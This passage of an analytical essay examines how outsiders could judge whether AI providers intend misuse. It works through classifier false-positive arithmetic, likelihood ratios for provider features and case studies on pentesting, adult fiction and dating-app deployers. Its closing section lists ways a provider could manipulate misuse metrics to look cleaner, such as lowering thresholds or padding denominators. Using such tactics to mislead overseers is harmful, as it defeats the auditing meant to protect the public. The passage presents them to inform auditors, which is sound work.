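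The privacy rules also hide rare misuse. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which presents an attack that extracts private information from Clio-style summaries, gives the example of dropping any cluster with fewer than 50 conversations. The system would probably drop the conversations of one person planning a shooting at this stage, along with those of a single account that generated thousands of fake reviews. The attack also shows that providers have a genuine reason not to publish finer detail.

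Anthropic and OpenAI also publish reports on misuse they have stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and seven kinds of harm, from cyberattacks to weapons development. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes cases of romance scams and covert influence operations.

These reports are good evidence that the companies look for abuse and act on some of it, but they don't show how common abuse is. Anthropic acknowledges that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. It also reports that only one of them, a case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), involved its Fable or Mythos models. Stronger safeguards on those models may explain this, but so might fewer users or abuse that is harder to detect.

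Each provider also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. The provider whose model made the videos might have seen only a request for a street scene, and the propaganda might have become obvious only after someone added a caption.

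### What outsiders cannot check

Megaupload's accusers and defenders have access to the same databases of the site's uploads, according to the US Department of Justice's *Release For Victim Notification*. The databases include the hash of every file, which a copyright owner can compare with the hashes of its own works. The list of hashes alone takes up more than eight gigabytes.

Even with good records, the share of misuse can be very uncertain. Techdirt's *New Study Highlights How Megaupload Took Down Over 10 Million Non-Infringing Files* describes a study in which raters classed 31 percent of uploads as infringing and 4.3 percent as clearly legitimate. They could not determine or agree on the status of the remaining 65 percent. The infringing share could therefore be anywhere from 31 to about 96 percent, before accounting for errors in the sample. Techdirt emphasised the lower bound for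 lawful use, at least 10.75 million of an estimated 250 million uploads, but a prosecutor could emphasise that raters found about seven infringing uploads for every one they classed as clearly legitimate.

Outsiders know much less about AI models. They cannot check how many conversations a provider's classifiers flag, how many flags are wrong, how many confirmed abusers still have accounts, or how much those abusers pay. The Clio study left out business customers and everyone who uses Claude through its API, so it contains nothing about deployers.

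A provider's silence about usage data isn't evidence of guilt, since honest and dishonest providers alike would be reluctant to publish it. Tamkin and colleagues note that providers face competitive pressure to keep this data private, because it would reveal their customers to rivals.

### A classifier that is usually wrong

Suppose that a court orders a provider to hand over its flags. The numbers in this example are invented.

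Users have 1,000,000 conversations with a model, and 0.1 percent of them, or 1,000, are misuse. A classifier catches 90 percent of the misuse and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else:

- It correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 abusive conversations.
- It wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 innocent ones.
- Of the 10,890 flags, about 8 percent are right.

The classifier is fairly good, but innocent conversations are so much more common that its mistakes outnumber its successes by eleven to one.

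An accuser could truthfully tell a jury that the company's own system flagged 10,890 dangerous-looking conversations and that staff acted on only 900 of them. This would sound terrible even if staff had responded perfectly, acting on exactly the 900 conversations that warranted it.

The number of flags is also a poor measure of how much misuse there is. If nobody misused the model, the classifier would still produce 10,000 flags. If misuse doubled to 2,000 conversations, the number of flags would rise by only 8 percent, to 11,780.

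A provider can correct for this if it knows the classifier's error rates. It subtracts the false alarm rate from the share of conversations flagged, then divides by the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Here that is (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), which gives back the true 0.1 percent. But the result is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the provider believed that rate was 0.9 percent instead of 1 percent, it would estimate misuse at 0.21 percent, about twice the real figure.

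Looking at whole accounts helps, but only to a degree, because the classifier's mistakes on one account usually aren't independent. If they were, a user with 100 innocent conversations would have a 63 percent chance of at least one flag, but ten flags would be very unlikely. A novelist writing about a poisoner, however, may set off the classifier every evening for a year, and somebody has to read a few pages to learn that the flags are mistaken.

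### From four features to a probability

A similar calculation uses likelihood ratios to estimate the odds that the provider itself intends misuse. It starts with the odds before considering the provider's features and multiplies them by the ratio for each piece of evidence. In this invented example, one provider in a hundred intends misuse, so the starting odds are 1 to 99.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of intent | Probability |
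|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Keeps no logs | 1.5 | 1.5 to 99 | 1.5% |
| Accepts anonymous payment | 3 | 4.5 to 99 | 4% |
| Advertises the model for a named crime | 30 | 135 to 99 | 58% |
| Keeps paying abusers after notice | 10 | 1,350 to 99 | 93% |

The two privacy features leave the probability at about 4 percent, so on that evidence alone most providers of this kind would have an innocent explanation. The advertisement raises the probability far more, because hardly any honest company would publish one like it.

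Even at 93 percent, about one in fifteen providers with all four features would be innocent. That error rate might be acceptable to a jury in a civil case, but it should worry a jury in a criminal trial.

The starting odds matter as much as the evidence, and nobody has counted how many AI providers want misuse. If one in a thousand did, a provider with the same four features would have about a 57 percent probability of wanting it. An accuser who has already decided that the whole industry is corrupt needs very little evidence to reach near-certainty.

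### Evidence with a common cause

As with Megaupload's features, multiplying the ratios gives too much weight to evidence with a common cause. A company that sells privacy will probably both keep no logs and accept anonymous payment, so the ratio for anonymous payment should compare only providers that keep no logs. The combined ratio for the two features might then be 3 instead of 4.5.

The same problem affects the stronger evidence. Suppose an outside marketer wrote the criminal advertisement and nobody at the company checked it. A company that careless is also likely to neglect its abuse reports, so once we know about the advertisement, keeping the abusers might have a ratio of 2 instead of 10. With both corrections, the probability falls from 93 to about 65 percent.

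Indifferent providers also make intent harder to infer, because "does not intend misuse" covers both companies that try hard to prevent it and companies that don't care. Suppose that after a specific notice about a paying abuser, 80 percent of providers that want misuse keep the customer, as do 60 percent of indifferent providers and 2 percent of careful ones. If a tenth of the providers that don't intend misuse are indifferent, a provider that wants misuse is about 10 times as likely to keep the abuser as one that doesn't. If half are indifferent, it is about 2.6 times as likely.

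Keeping the abuser is therefore strong evidence that a provider isn't careful (a ratio of 40), but it barely distinguishes a provider that wants misuse from one that only wants the money (a ratio of 1.3).

### A model for breaking into computers

A small company sells a model that finds weaknesses in computer systems and writes code to exploit them. The company has removed most of the refusals a general assistant would have.

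Companies hire security testers to attack their networks with permission, and a tester can't use a model that refuses to attack anything. The ratio for missing refusals is therefore close to one in this market, although they would be suspicious in a homework assistant. Anonymous payment is more suspicious here than usual, because professional testers generally work under contracts and want an invoice.

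It would help if the provider asked customers to prove that they had permission to attack their targets. Honest testers have a signed agreement anyway, so the check would take them a few minutes. If we give anonymous payment a likelihood ratio of 5 and the missing check a likelihood ratio of 4, starting odds of 1 to 99 become 20 to 99, a probability of about 17 percent. That is high enough to justify questioning the company but far too low to establish intent.

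Even a careful provider would sell to some criminals. Anthropic describes an attacker linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms. He claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies he had also broken into and extorted. Such rewards normally go to honest researchers, so a provider that checked his professional record might have found it reassuring.

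In another of these cases, an attacker used a customer's stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks. The provider's records would show the paying customer attacking other companies, although that customer was one of the victims. Before treating a retained account as evidence of intent, an accuser should find out who was using it.

### An adult fiction service

Another company offers a model that writes explicit stories for adults. The company deletes the stories after each session, accepts prepaid cards and bills customers under a neutral name.

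Nearly any honest company in this business would do the same, because many customers would be embarrassed if their families or employers found out. The ratios for all of these features are therefore close to one, so the features barely change the probability of intended misuse. The explicit content isn't evidence of it either, because that is the lawful product.

An accuser first has to say what the misuse is, such as writing sexual stories about a real colleague to humiliate her. A form that asks for "your character's name" would be useless as evidence of intent, but one that asks for a person's real name, workplace and a link to their profile would be quite strong evidence, because people writing fiction don't need the link.

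Flags are even less useful here than in the earlier example, because lawful stories resemble the forbidden ones. If the classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of lawful stories and everything else stays the same, it produces 900 correct flags and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2 percent of its flags are correct. An investigator could report more than 50,000 flagged stories from a service even though almost all its customers were writing about imaginary adults.

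The company's response to a victim is much better evidence. If the colleague sends the company a story about herself and asks it to block her name, hardly any honest customer loses anything when it agrees, so refusing would suggest that the company values the customers who write about her.

### A deployer whose customers are scammers

In the hardest case, a deployer builds an app on another company's general-purpose model to help shy people write dating messages, and some customers use the app for romance scams.

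The deployers in published misuse reports are often criminals. Anthropic (2025) described a romance scam bot and a shop for stolen payment cards, both running on AI models, and the company's September 2026 report includes a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud their users. Once investigators know an app is fake, they don't need to infer much from its features.

Here the app is real, and neither company sees everything. The model provider may see the messages but not who sent them or which strangers received them. The deployer knows its customers and receives complaints from victims, but it may lack a classifier as good as the provider's.

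If the deployer sends a million conversations a month, the classifier from the first example will flag about 10,000 of them even if every customer is honest, so this total doesn't prove that the deployer wants scammers. The model provider would learn more by comparing the deployer with other dating apps of the same size, and still more by sending the deployer 100 confirmed scams and seeing what it did with those accounts.

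Evidence about one company also shouldn't automatically count against the other. If the deployer advertises that its app can "keep ten lonely widows talking at once", it has come close to confessing its intent, but the advertisement isn't evidence of the model provider's intent unless someone there saw it.

Suppose somebody did. The provider could cut off the whole app, but then thousands of shy people would lose it too, much as a whole hospital would lose internet access if Cox disconnected it over one patient's downloads. Giving the deployer a week to remove the scammers would be consistent with wanting them gone. Offering the deployer a larger discount for the extra traffic would be very hard to distinguish from what Direct Sales did for Dr Tate.

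### Errors in both directions

Any rule for deciding which providers to accuse will accuse some innocent ones and miss some guilty ones. Imagine 10,000 providers, of which 100 intend misuse. Suppose 45 of those 100 and 990 of the other 9,900 keep no logs and accept anonymous payment. An authority that accused every provider with both features would accuse 990 innocent companies and 45 guilty ones, and would miss the other 55 guilty ones.

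The authority could accuse only providers whose advertisements named a crime. If 30 of the 100 guilty companies and 99 of the innocent ones had such an advertisement, perhaps because a careless marketer wrote it, the authority would accuse far fewer innocent companies. It would also miss the 70 guilty companies that had no such advertisement.

Guilty providers would adapt, too. Once they know what counts as evidence, they can stop advertising crimes, write a strict policy and keep sensitive decisions out of their messages. Some of the numbers are just as easy to manipulate:

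- **The threshold.** A provider can make the classifier less sensitive and announce that flags have fallen by half.
- **The denominator.** If 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations are abusive, adding 9,000,000 automated one-line requests cuts the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 percent without stopping a single abuser.
- **The bans.** Closing 50,000 free spam accounts makes an impressive total, even if the 50 fraudsters who pay the most are still there.
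- **The exclusions.** A provider can move its worst customers to business contracts, which its published analysis leaves out.

A provider could also make any of these changes for honest reasons. A classifier that is wrong 92 percent of the time probably should be less sensitive, and business customers have good reasons to want their data excluded. Each change therefore has a modest ratio, and we would again need to know why the provider made it.

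An outside auditor could avoid much of the manipulation by drawing a random sample from all the traffic, including business customers, and having people read it. But measuring rare misuse requires a large sample. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, an auditor who reads 1,000 conversations has a 37 percent chance of finding no misuse. With 10,000, the auditor would usually find between 4 and 17 cases, enough for a usable estimate, but reviewers would have to read nearly 10,000 private conversations from people who had done nothing wrong.
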